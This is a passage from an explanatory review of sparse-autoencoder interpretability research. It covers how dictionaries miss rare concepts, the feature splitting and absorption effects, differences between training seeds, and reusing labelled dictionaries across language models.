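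The dictionaries' training data closely resembled Sonnet's own, so a name that was rare in one was rare in the other. This makes it unclear which dataset determines whether a dictionary has a feature for that name. If it is the dictionary's, researchers can add more text on the subjects they care about. Extra text would help less if it is Sonnet's, because the model may represent rare things too weakly for a dictionary to pick up.

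The dictionaries' training data also contained no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with its users, so a concept the model uses mainly when acting as an assistant could be common in those conversations but very rare in the data. Some latents learned from other text were still active in conversations with users. For example, one that is active on dialogue in ordinary text is also active when Sonnet answers a user, and pushing it to a negative value made the model describe itself as a person. But this can only happen with latents that the dictionary was able to learn from its training text.

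### GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on a late layer of GPT-4. Only 7% of the latents were dead, so it had more working latents than Anthropic's largest dictionary. To measure how much the dictionary missed, they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. GPT-4 then predicted the next token about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

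A more common measure makes the same dictionary look almost perfect. It compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by setting all the activations to zero. Suppose GPT-4's loss (its average prediction error) is 2.00 normally, 12.00 with zeros and 2.18 with the reconstruction. The dictionary then recovers

(12.00 − 2.18) / (12.00 − 2.00) = 98.2%

of the loss. These losses are invented, but 98.2% is the score the dictionary really got. The score is high because a model with its activations set to zero is useless, so almost anything is a large improvement. The remaining 0.18 may look negligible, but for a strong model an improvement of that size can take many times more training.

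Anyone who relied on this dictionary to understand GPT-4 would have been studying something that performed like a considerably weaker model. But the 10% figure does not mean that the dictionary missed 90% of GPT-4's concepts, because each increase in compute improves a language model's loss less than the one before, and reconstruction errors can also disturb concepts that the dictionary does contain. The figure also does not show that the dictionary lost exactly what the last tenfold increase in compute had added.

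Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for how the error changes with the number of latents n and the number allowed to be active at once. With 32 active latents, it works out as

unexplained share of variance ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

and gives these values for explained variance:

| Number of latents | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.58 |
| 1 million | 0.64 |
| 16.8 million | 0.70 |
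| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.75 |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 0.80 |

Going from 16.8 million latents to a billion would add only five percentage points. If the formula continues to hold, adding latents would never reduce the error below the constant 0.20. Allowing 128 active latents instead of 32 lowers this constant only to about 0.18.

This becomes harder as the subject model gets larger. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on a series of models with the same design as GPT-4. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and each additional latent reduced the error by less. A dictionary of fixed size would therefore describe each new generation less completely. This supports the second premise of the worry, but it could happen without any unfamiliar concepts, since a larger model might simply know about more towns, people and chemical compounds.

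Gao and colleagues found that the training data needed for a GPT-4 dictionary grew more slowly than the number of latents, n, roughly as n^0.65. At that rate, training 85 times as many latents would take about 1,500 times as much compute, compared with about 7,000 times if data grew in proportion to latents. But they expect the trend to break down, because each latent would eventually have hardly any training examples.

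"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also used training passages of only 64 tokens, and acknowledges that this may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. A concept that depends on comparing payments across a long set of accounts would never come up in such a passage, however common it was in GPT-4's work.

### Dark matter

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of a model's activations that dictionaries fail to reconstruct, which they call dark matter. Some of it should consist of features that the dictionary has not learned yet, but the rest may not.

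Suppose an activation has three numbers, each measuring one feature, and the dictionary has latents for only the first two. The activation (2, 1, 3) then leaves an error of (0, 0, 3). The error always equals the third number, so a linear formula (a weighted sum of the activation's numbers) predicts it perfectly. But if the encoder gets the first feature wrong only when the second is also present, no linear formula can predict the error exactly.

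Engels and colleagues looked for the linear formula that best predicted the error of dictionaries trained on the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It typically predicted about half of the error. As the dictionaries grew, the predictable part shrank, as expected if it contained missing features. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the middle layers when the number of active latents was fixed, and fell slightly in some other layers.

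They then trained new sparse autoencoders on each part of the error separately. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, so they suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer unlearned features, but not that it contains none. A better procedure for choosing which latents should be active reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the unpredictable part.

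Nobody knows what the unpredictable part is. It could be noise, encoder errors, or information the model stores in some form other than a sum of directions. In the last case, some concepts would be missing from every dictionary of this kind, like the tacit knowledge Dennett described. Engels and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries may not be the best way to explain more of a model.

Researchers can measure the reconstruction error for every token, so they can tell when a dictionary describes an activation badly. This partly answers the third premise of the worry, that the tools give no warning. But a dictionary that leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained in ordinary text already has a large error, and one more missing concept would barely change it. Larger and smaller dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens, so a large error may only mean that the token is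 hard to reconstruct.

### Dictionaries in 2026

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are now far behind the best models, but most public dictionaries for newer models are much smaller than theirs. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries for every layer of seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The largest have about 131,000 latents, while Anthropic's largest dictionary in 2024 had 256 times as many. The largest dictionaries in *Llama Scope* (2024) are the same size as Qwen-Scope's, and a few in Google's Gemma Scope reach a million latents. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet applied to Qwen's models, a concept would have to occur about 7,600 times per billion tokens to have an even chance of getting a latent.

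An incomplete dictionary is enough for many purposes, because some problems can be fixed with a single useful latent. The Qwen Team investigated why a model sometimes switched to Chinese in the middle of an English answer. They found a strongly active latent for Chinese text and stopped the problem by suppressing it.

Most Qwen-Scope dictionaries describe base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries for the instruction-following versions of Qwen3, which are closer to what people use. But these dictionaries were trained on educational web pages, so concepts that matter mainly in conversations could still be too rare in the training data to get their own latents.

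Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested five public collections and found that explained variance can be badly misleading. Language models produce a few enormous activation values, called massive activations, on certain tokens. Other tokens attend to these tokens by default, and the values have little to do with what the text is about. In the middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance can lie along the single direction these values create.

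Suppose that direction accounts for 99.9% of the variance. A dictionary reproduces it perfectly but misses 30% of everything else. The unexplained share is then

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.30 = 0.0003

so the dictionary seems to explain 99.97% of the variance. Something very close to this happened with Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan's dictionary for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance and left 33% of the rest unexplained.

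Here are results for a middle or later layer from each collection, with and without the dominant direction:

| Collection and subject model | Latents | Explained variance | Without the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | 131,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 66,000 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
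| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3 8B | 66,000 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The rows differ in the number of active latents, so they can't be used to rank the collections. The Qwen row leaves out the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations, which the Qwen Team also removed during training. Including those tokens raises explained variance to 0.77, but the error outside the dominant direction becomes about 21 times larger than the variance there. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) likewise found that a tiny share of tokens accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error in several layers of Qwen3-8B, and excluded them before computing its scores.

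Massive activations also affect what a dictionary learns. The dictionary can build the dominant direction from many different sets of latents, and each training run learns a different set. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in a dictionary from a second run. Delisle and Tan fixed most of this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

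The repair did less for the dictionary as a whole, where only 44% to 68% of all latents had a match in a second run. A concept can be missing from one dictionary by chance and appear in another of the same size, so training several is sensible before concluding that a model lacks a concept. The repair reduced the error outside the dominant direction by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models, so most of what these dictionaries leave out has some other cause.

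### Rare concepts and unfamiliar ones

Every item missing in the borough test is an ordinary human concept. The same is true of a case in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, where a dictionary for an image model had no latent for birds with purple undersides. The paper attributes the gap to the rarity of such birds in the photographs.

These tests could only find missing concepts that people can name, because they start from a list of such concepts. Nobody can count how often an unnamed concept occurs in a billion tokens. The results are therefore strong evidence that dictionaries are missing concepts, but no evidence either way about whether humans lack some of those concepts too.

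If an unfamiliar concept mattered in only a few situations, a dictionary would probably miss it for the same reason it would miss an obscure borough. If a stronger model used the concept constantly, a new dictionary might well have a latent for it, and the difficulty would be to label it. Dictionaries are most likely to cover risks that people have written about at length, which include many of the dangers people already worry about. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, betrayal, flattery and biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, and they were not surprised, given how many stories about such things must have been in its training data.

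The missing boroughs also complicate comparisons between older and newer models. If a concept found in a newer model has no latent in the older model's dictionary, researchers cannot conclude that the older model lacked the concept, because the dictionary may have missed it.

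## Feature splitting: new concepts or finer versions of old ones?

Many of the latents that a larger dictionary adds only divide up something a smaller one already covered. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave the first well-known example in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and about 131,000 latents on a small one-layer language model. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a format that writes computer data as random-looking strings of letters and digits. A larger one had three. One was active on the letters in such strings and another on the digits. The third seemed at first to be active on an arbitrary subset of the strings, but it turned out to respond to those that encode ordinary (ASCII) text.

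The finer latents separate letters from digits, a distinction the model can use to predict the next token because of how the tokenizer divides text. After the token "7", for example, the next token can't be "8", since the tokenizer would have made "78" a single token.

In this example, finer concepts appeared when Bricken and colleagues enlarged the dictionary. The model stayed the same, so it had represented these distinctions all along. Feature splitting therefore doesn't show that stronger models form new concepts, but it does make the dictionaries of two models harder to compare.

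### Why a sparsity penalty favours splitting

Suppose a model represents "red" and "triangle" as two directions at right angles, each at strength 1 when present. One dictionary has a latent for each. Another has a third latent for "red triangle", and when that one is active the other two stay silent. Both reconstruct every picture perfectly, but they differ in the sum of latent values, which the sparsity penalty keeps low:

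| Picture | Number of pictures | Sum per picture, two latents | Sum per picture, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, no triangle | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle, not red | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Red triangle | 10 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Neither | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for 100 pictures | | 50 | 44.1 |

The value 1.41 is the square root of 2, the length of the diagonal between the two directions. The dictionary with the extra latent has the lower loss, although it contains no extra information. If training counts active latents instead of adding up their values, the total falls from 50 to 40.

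Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give the general formula. If p(A) and p(B) are the shares of inputs with each feature and p(A and B) is the share with both, the average number of active latents is

p(A) + p(B) without a combined latent
p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) with one

The second number is always lower if the features ever occur together. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose judging a dictionary by how many bits it takes to state which latents are active. In the example above, this takes about 1.60 bits per picture with two latents and 1.66 with three, so adding the combined latent makes the description longer. If 18 of the 20 triangles were red, the figures would be 1.60 and 1.35, and the combined latent would make it shorter. This fits the intuition that a combination should have its own latent only if it is common enough.

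Splitting can occur even when a feature contains no finer concepts. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with exactly two true features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. Anyone who interpreted the 1,000 latents one by one would have been looking for distinctions that did not exist.

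### Absorption: a general latent with holes

Absorption is a related effect in which the general latent remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a model has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short", and that 10 out of 100 words that begin with S are "short". If both latents are active on "short", the latent values across the 100 words add up to 90 + 20 = 110. But if the latent for "short" also encodes that the word begins with S, the general latent can be inactive on that word. The total then falls to about 104, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

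Absorption happens in real dictionaries. In one for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", but a latent for that word did. When researchers switched off the "short" latent, the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 points relative to the other letters. Switching off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 35%, and it rose with dictionary size. Shi and colleagues note that these measurements cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

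Absorption supports the worry's third premise, that the tools give no warning. The words that activate the general latent most strongly do begin with S, so its label looks right, and explained variance does not fall. A latent labelled "deception" could similarly fail to activate on particular kinds of deception that were common enough to get their own latents. The information would still be in the dictionary, but someone who watched only the general latent would miss it.

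### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a way to distinguish latents that add information from latents that rework information a smaller dictionary already has. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small, then added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the added latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

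Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted the latents by cosine similarity to their closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A latent that scored below 0.7 usually lowered the error, so they classed all such latents as novel.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) summarise the result as one third of latents being novel when a dictionary doubles in size. When the dictionary grows from 768 to 1,536 latents, Leask and colleagues count 657 novel latents, or 43% of the larger dictionary. Adding these latents to the smaller dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%, about half the difference in error between the two dictionaries. The exact share of novel latents depends on the cut-off, which Leask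 and colleagues chose after looking at the data and set at 0.4 for dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B.

One of the novel latents was active on the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3, and the smaller dictionary did considerably worse on text where this latent was active. "Novel" here means new to the dictionary, because GPT-2 already represented the phrase, much as Claude 3 Sonnet could already name the London boroughs missing from its dictionary.

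Many of the other latents in the larger dictionaries were combinations. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents to approximate each direction as a sum of a few more basic ones. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, German, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest may be noise, or it may be information the parts miss, such as what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

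### Matryoshka dictionaries

An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct activations only with its complete dictionary, so a general latent can leave some of its cases to more specific ones. Bussmann and colleagues prevent this by requiring the first part of the dictionary to work without the rest. They call the result a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, after the Russian nesting dolls. With three nested sizes, for example, the loss might be

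loss = (error with latents 1 to 1,000) + (error with latents 1 to 4,000) + (error with all 16,000)

while a separate rule limits how many latents can be active.

A small model trained on children's stories illustrates the problem. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent was active on words such as "she" and "girl" and on names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent was no longer active on Lily, because Lily had her own latent. In a Matryoshka dictionary, a latent for Lily might come after the first 1,000. The first 1,000 would then have to reconstruct "Lily" without it, and the error would rise if the general latent were inactive.

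On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka dictionaries had much less absorption and reconstructed activations slightly less well. Shi and colleagues also cite a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries across seven designs, in which going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse in every design except Matryoshka. They caution that the Matryoshka method builds in a hierarchy, so finding one in the resulting dictionary does not show that the model uses it.

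### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

Two dictionaries can also differ by chance. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model and text, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial values. They paired latents across the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7. In dictionaries with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared.

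More training raised the overlap between runs, while more latents lowered it. After nine runs on a smaller model, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had appeared in no other run. Some of these were easy to interpret. For example, one was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity well, but its closest counterpart in another run responded to something unrelated.

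Other researchers found much more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training runs on GPT-2 were robust to the seed, and Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents recurred. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference partly to size and partly to method. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on the latent values agreed more often than those trained with a cap on the number of active latents.

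In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent of one dictionary reappeared in the others. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the others or almost none.

| Study | Subject model | Latents | Sparsity rule | Average share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 3,072 | Penalty on values | 94% |
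| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Cap on number active | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Cap on number active | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Cap on number active | 30% |

(Paulo and Belrose's definition of a match is somewhat stricter than the other two.)

The latents that did not recur mattered little. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones were less active, and this still had far less effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions. Many of the unstable latents responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Together, however, the unstable latents of each run covered roughly the same region of the activation space, much as two grids drawn at different angles can cover the same field. They also built a dictionary from the latents that recurred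 most often across runs, and after a little more training it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one.

This is reassuring about average performance but less so about rare concepts. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and a concept that matters in only a few situations will also have little effect on average.

Seed dependence makes the worry harder to test. A second dictionary trained on the same Llama model with a different seed would leave 70% of latents unmatched. Finding that 65% of the latents in a stronger model's dictionary have no match in a weaker model's would therefore not be enough to show a large ontology gap.

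### The case for a fixed set of features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a fixed list of features may underlie this variation. They assume that every activation is the sum of a few directions, called atoms, from one list, and that atoms occur in a rich enough variety of combinations. They prove that, under these assumptions, a smaller dictionary can describe every activation exactly only if it sometimes uses at least twice as many active latents.

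They then prove what they call the recovery principle. A dictionary that is too small for the whole list still recovers the most common atoms, and larger dictionaries keep these and add rarer ones. The proof guarantees that a dictionary of m latents recovers an atom if

p ≥ C × T(m)

where p is the share of inputs in which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms after the m most common, and C is a constant. The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, for example, a dictionary has to be 100 times larger to guarantee ten times as many atoms. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more than this.

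The principle and the calculation about red triangles reach different conclusions because they assume different sparsity rules. In the calculation, training always rewards activating fewer latents. Peng and colleagues instead allow each input as many active latents as it has atoms. Under that rule, a latent for "red triangle" gives no sparsity benefit and uses up a latent that could represent another atom.

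Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, mainly so that computers can search for texts with similar meanings. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts. Of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary. When they matched latents by the texts that activated them instead of by direction, the figures were 60% and 66%. If larger dictionaries only split what smaller ones contain, the original latents should have gradually disappeared.

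Dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text matched in between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, at most 15% matched. Still, a 26% match means that the choice of text can change about three quarters of a dictionary.

These results conflict less with Paulo and Belrose's than they first seem to. A dictionary of 4,096 latents contains mainly common features, while one with 131,000 also contains many rare ones. If the recovery principle is right, the common features should recur and the rare ones should vary, which is roughly the pattern Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2.

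### General features that vanish and return

Since the theory also covers features that occur only together with a broader one, it implies that splitting should be temporary. A general feature may disappear as a dictionary grows, but it should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both the general feature and its special cases. Peng and colleagues found such a case in Gemini's latents for text beginning with the letter "a". The table shows the share of inputs with each two-letter beginning on which the most general "a" latent was active:

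| Latents in dictionary | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of those cases instead. The largest dictionary had separate latents for the two-letter beginnings and also a general one that was active on nearly all of them.

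However, the smaller dictionaries also had a tighter limit on active latents, 32 for the smallest compared with 128 for the largest. When Peng and colleagues used the largest dictionary's limit for all sizes, the general feature no longer disappeared and returned. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from too strict a limit on active latents.

The largest Gemini dictionary contained 114,762 pairs of latents in which one was more specific than the other. Some pairs form chains, such as food to potatoes to hash browns, or music to jazz to John Coltrane. Some splits also separated unrelated concepts that had shared a latent. One latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, while the largest dictionary had a separate latent for each.

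All of this evidence comes from embedding models, which do not generate text, so it does not cover anything a language model represents only while writing an answer. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of other models next.

### The case that dictionaries must split hierarchies

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a very different conclusion for dictionaries trained with a penalty on the sum of latent values. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when a particular other latent is also active. "Labrador" and "dog" therefore cannot both be latents with their ordinary meanings, because every labrador is a dog. Training can always lower the penalty by moving the dog information into the labrador latent, as in the calculation about "short". The general latent then means "dog other than a labrador", so in this account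 absorption is a form of splitting.

With enough latents, splitting continues almost without limit. Any input that activates two latents could be described more sparsely by a single latent pointing in its direction, so a very wide dictionary ends up with a separate latent for nearly every distinct direction in its training data. The Gemini dictionaries, by contrast, had a fixed cap on active latents, and training did not reward them for using fewer.

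Dorrell checked the condition on a dictionary for GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, no pair violated it on text like the training data. Violations appeared when he applied the dictionary to French and German Wikipedia and to computer code. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent that normally marked French loan words was active almost everywhere, including whenever a certain grammatical latent was active. Violations also became more common when he applied the dictionary to layers further from the one it came from. The check could therefore provide an easy warning that a dictionary no longer fits what it is being used to describe, although it would not reveal what was missing. The worry's third premise depends on there being no such warning.

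The two theories differ on whether a good dictionary can contain a hierarchy, but in both, splitting results from the rule that keeps latents sparse. If a dictionary has "labrador" and "poodle" but no "dog", we can infer little about whether the model represents dogs in general. Similarly, a sudden increase in narrow latents doesn't necessarily mean that the model has started to use narrower concepts.

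### Keeping the dictionary fixed and changing the model

To find out whether stronger models form new concepts, researchers would have to do the opposite of what Bricken and colleagues did. They would keep the dictionary's size fixed and train it on a series of increasingly capable models, with the same text and the same sparsity rule each time. Directions in one model mean nothing in another, so they would match latents by which texts activate them. (Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several models at once, avoid this step.)

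Researchers would also need at least two dictionaries for each model. Suppose 80% of the stronger model's latents have no match in the weaker model's dictionary, and 70% have no match in a second dictionary for the stronger model. Only the difference of ten percentage points would then suggest that the models differ. This evidence would be more convincing if the difference grew steadily from one model to the next.

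Even this comparison could miss new concepts that are rare in the dictionaries' training text, so that text would have to include many of the tasks on which the stronger model does better.

Several studies partly address this question. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on a series of models of increasing size, but they measured how much the dictionaries missed and didn't match individual latents. Bricken and colleagues found that dictionaries for different small language models were mostly similar. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with different random seeds agreed less for Llama 3 8B than for smaller models, but the Llama dictionaries were also larger, so either the model or the dictionary size could be the reason. If the model is the reason, chance differences between dictionaries will make it harder to compare models as they improve.

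Peng and colleagues matched two dictionaries of 131,072 latents each, one for Gemini and one for Nemotron. About 11,000 latents, or 8%, matched with an activity correlation of 0.7 or more, and about 27,000 matched at a threshold of 0.5. Some shared latents were very specialised, such as those for trigonometric half-angle identities and for species of milkvetch, a flowering plant. But neither model is a stronger version of the other, and without a second dictionary of this size for each model, it is unclear how many of the unmatched latents reflect a difference between the models.

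Peng and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more of a single list of atoms that all models share. An older vocabulary would then remain accurate for the concepts it covers, and researchers would only have to add to it. Their experiments do not test this, because they varied the dictionary's size and training text but not the model's capability.

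## Reusing one model's labelled dictionary on another model

If an older vocabulary stays accurate for the concepts it covers, researchers can save a lot of work by reusing it. Without reuse, they have to build a new dictionary for every layer they want to read in each new model, then label every latent and check every label. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, call this repeated work a "transparency tax". They note that it typically involves processing billions of tokens, and estimate that reusing a labelled dictionary reduces the resources needed to interpret a new model by a factor of 10 to 100.

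The worry that stronger models may have concepts missing from older vocabularies applies most directly to reusing a dictionary. A team that does this starts from a fixed list of concepts, whereas training a new dictionary for each model gives it at least a chance of finding a latent for a new concept.

### Rotating one model onto another's dictionary

Puri and colleagues started with a public dictionary of about 16,000 labelled latents for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They call this dictionary a Concept Atlas. They mapped eight other models onto it, including GPT-2 and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They expected this to work partly because of the Platonic representation hypothesis.

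The method needs only text that both models can read. The team ran 500,000 sentences through each model. For every sentence, they recorded the highest value each atlas latent reached and the highest value each neuron in one layer of the subject model reached. This produced two tables with one row per sentence, A_c for the atlas and A_s for the subject model. They scaled all rows to the same length and looked for the matrix T that solves

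minimise ‖A_s − A_c Tᵀ‖² such that T Tᵀ = I

The condition restricts T to a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so it cannot stretch the space. Suppose the atlas has one latent for chess and one for dreams, and the subject model has two neurons. A sentence about chess gives (1, 0) in the atlas and (0.8, 0.6) in the neurons. A sentence about dreams gives (0, 1) in the atlas and (−0.6, 0.8) in the neurons. A rotation of about 37 degrees maps each atlas vector to its matching neuron vector. A researcher can then look for chess in the subject model along (0.8, 0.6), without training or labelling a dictionary for that model.

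To test the translation, Puri and colleagues picked 100 atlas latents at random and ranked 500,000 new sentences twice, once by the latent's value and once by how well each sentence matched the translated direction in the subject model. They compared the rankings by average precision. If three sentences belong at the top and the translation puts them in places 1, 3 and 6, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72. The rotation scored between 0.36 and 0.49, compared with 0.046 for a random order. Four other methods scored at most 0.24.

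As the subject models grew, the scores rose from 0.36 for GPT-2 to 0.49 for Ministral, which has 8 billion parameters. However, scores also varied between 0.38 and 0.49 across different layers of a single Llama model.

A second test went in the other direction, starting with neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that already had automatically written descriptions. A language model wrote 20 sentences to fit each description. The team ran these sentences through Gemma, translated the resulting atlas values into the Llama layer, and checked how high the original neuron ranked. Each neuron scored 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and the average score over 454 neurons was 0.97.

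The translated directions also influenced what Llama wrote. When Puri and colleagues pushed its activations along them in five layers at once, the share of texts about the intended topic rose by 85% of the maximum possible increase. With random directions, it rose by less than 2% of that maximum. When they pushed the model towards "London" during a joke-writing task, it wrote about a Londoner who brings a ladder to a party.

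### Where the two tests begin

The first test starts from atlas latents, so it measures whether Llama has something like each of Gemma's concepts. Concepts that only Llama has would not affect the score.

The second test begins with only those Llama neurons that people could already describe. Puri and colleagues kept a neuron if its description had scored above 0.75 on an automatic test of labels, and dropped it if the 20 sentences did not activate it most strongly. This left 454 of the layer's 14,336 neurons, or about 3%. The paper gives 0.015 as the score for random guessing, which matches guessing among 454 candidates, so the right neuron was apparently compared only with others that had passed the same filters. A neuron that responded to money moving in a circle but was labelled "invoices" would probably have failed those filters.

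The rotation also cannot show when a neuron matches nothing in the atlas. Each row of T describes one neuron in atlas terms, and the condition T Tᵀ = I gives every row a length of exactly 1, so a neuron for something that Gemma never learned gets a description as strong as any other. An ordinary regression would give such a neuron weights close to zero, which would hint that it has no match. Puri and colleagues tried regression too, but their procedure then rescales every row to length 1, which removes the hint.

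### One dictionary for four models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) train one dictionary from the start on four models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). The models share a numbered list of 32,768 latents, but each has its own encoder and its own direction for every latent. Because the models divide text into tokens differently, the team compares them only at points where all four have finished the same stretch of text. For example, if one model treats "1989" as a single token and another splits it into "198" and "9", the team compares them after the last digit.

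At each point, the method scales each model's latent values to the same overall size, adds up each latent's values across models and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals active. Each model's latent values then have to reconstruct its own activation and the activations of the other three models. Having to reconstruct the other models' activations ties each latent to the same concept in every model. In half of the training steps, the method selects latents using only one randomly chosen model's values, so that someone can later study a single model without running the others.

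The shared dictionary explained an average of 0.803 of the variance when selection was done for each model alone. Dictionaries trained separately for each model explained 0.831, so the shared one reached 96.6% of their performance.

Ognev and colleagues then froze the latents and their labels and attached new models, training only an encoder and a decoder for each. This usually took less than an hour on one graphics processor. They first left out each of the four models in turn and attached it afterwards. These models explained between 0.769 and 0.812 of the variance, on average 97.9% as much as a dedicated dictionary. Qwen3.5 2B, which has a partly different architecture, reached 97.2%. The instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 reached 100.6%, and Tencent's Hunyuan 1.8B reached 101.0%.

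The 97.9% figure compares the attached models with dedicated dictionaries trained for only eight passes through the data, the same number as the attached models. Compared with the fully trained dictionaries, the same four scores are about 94% to 96%. Ognev and colleagues also tried an alignment like Puri's on their own dictionary, but it reached only 67% and 69% of dedicated performance on the two models they tested.

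Good reconstruction alone is weak evidence that the concepts match. An attached model's encoder and decoder have as many adjustable numbers as a dictionary trained from scratch, so latent 8,319 could take on a new meaning in the new model during training and reconstruction could still be good. In an earlier set of runs, when the team removed the requirement that the models reconstruct one another, reconstruction barely changed, from 94.5% to 94.3% of dedicated performance. But the variance that one model's latent values explained in another model fell from 0.602 to 0.042.

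The agreement between individual latents is more convincing. When latents are chosen for each model separately, the median latent's values correlate at 0.785 across models, and the correlation is just as high for attached models. Of the 50 places in the text where a typical latent is most active in one model, about 31 are also in another model's top 50. By comparison, the best matches between dictionaries trained separately for different models correlate at about 0.43, and even two dictionaries trained for the same model with different random seeds reach only 0.77.

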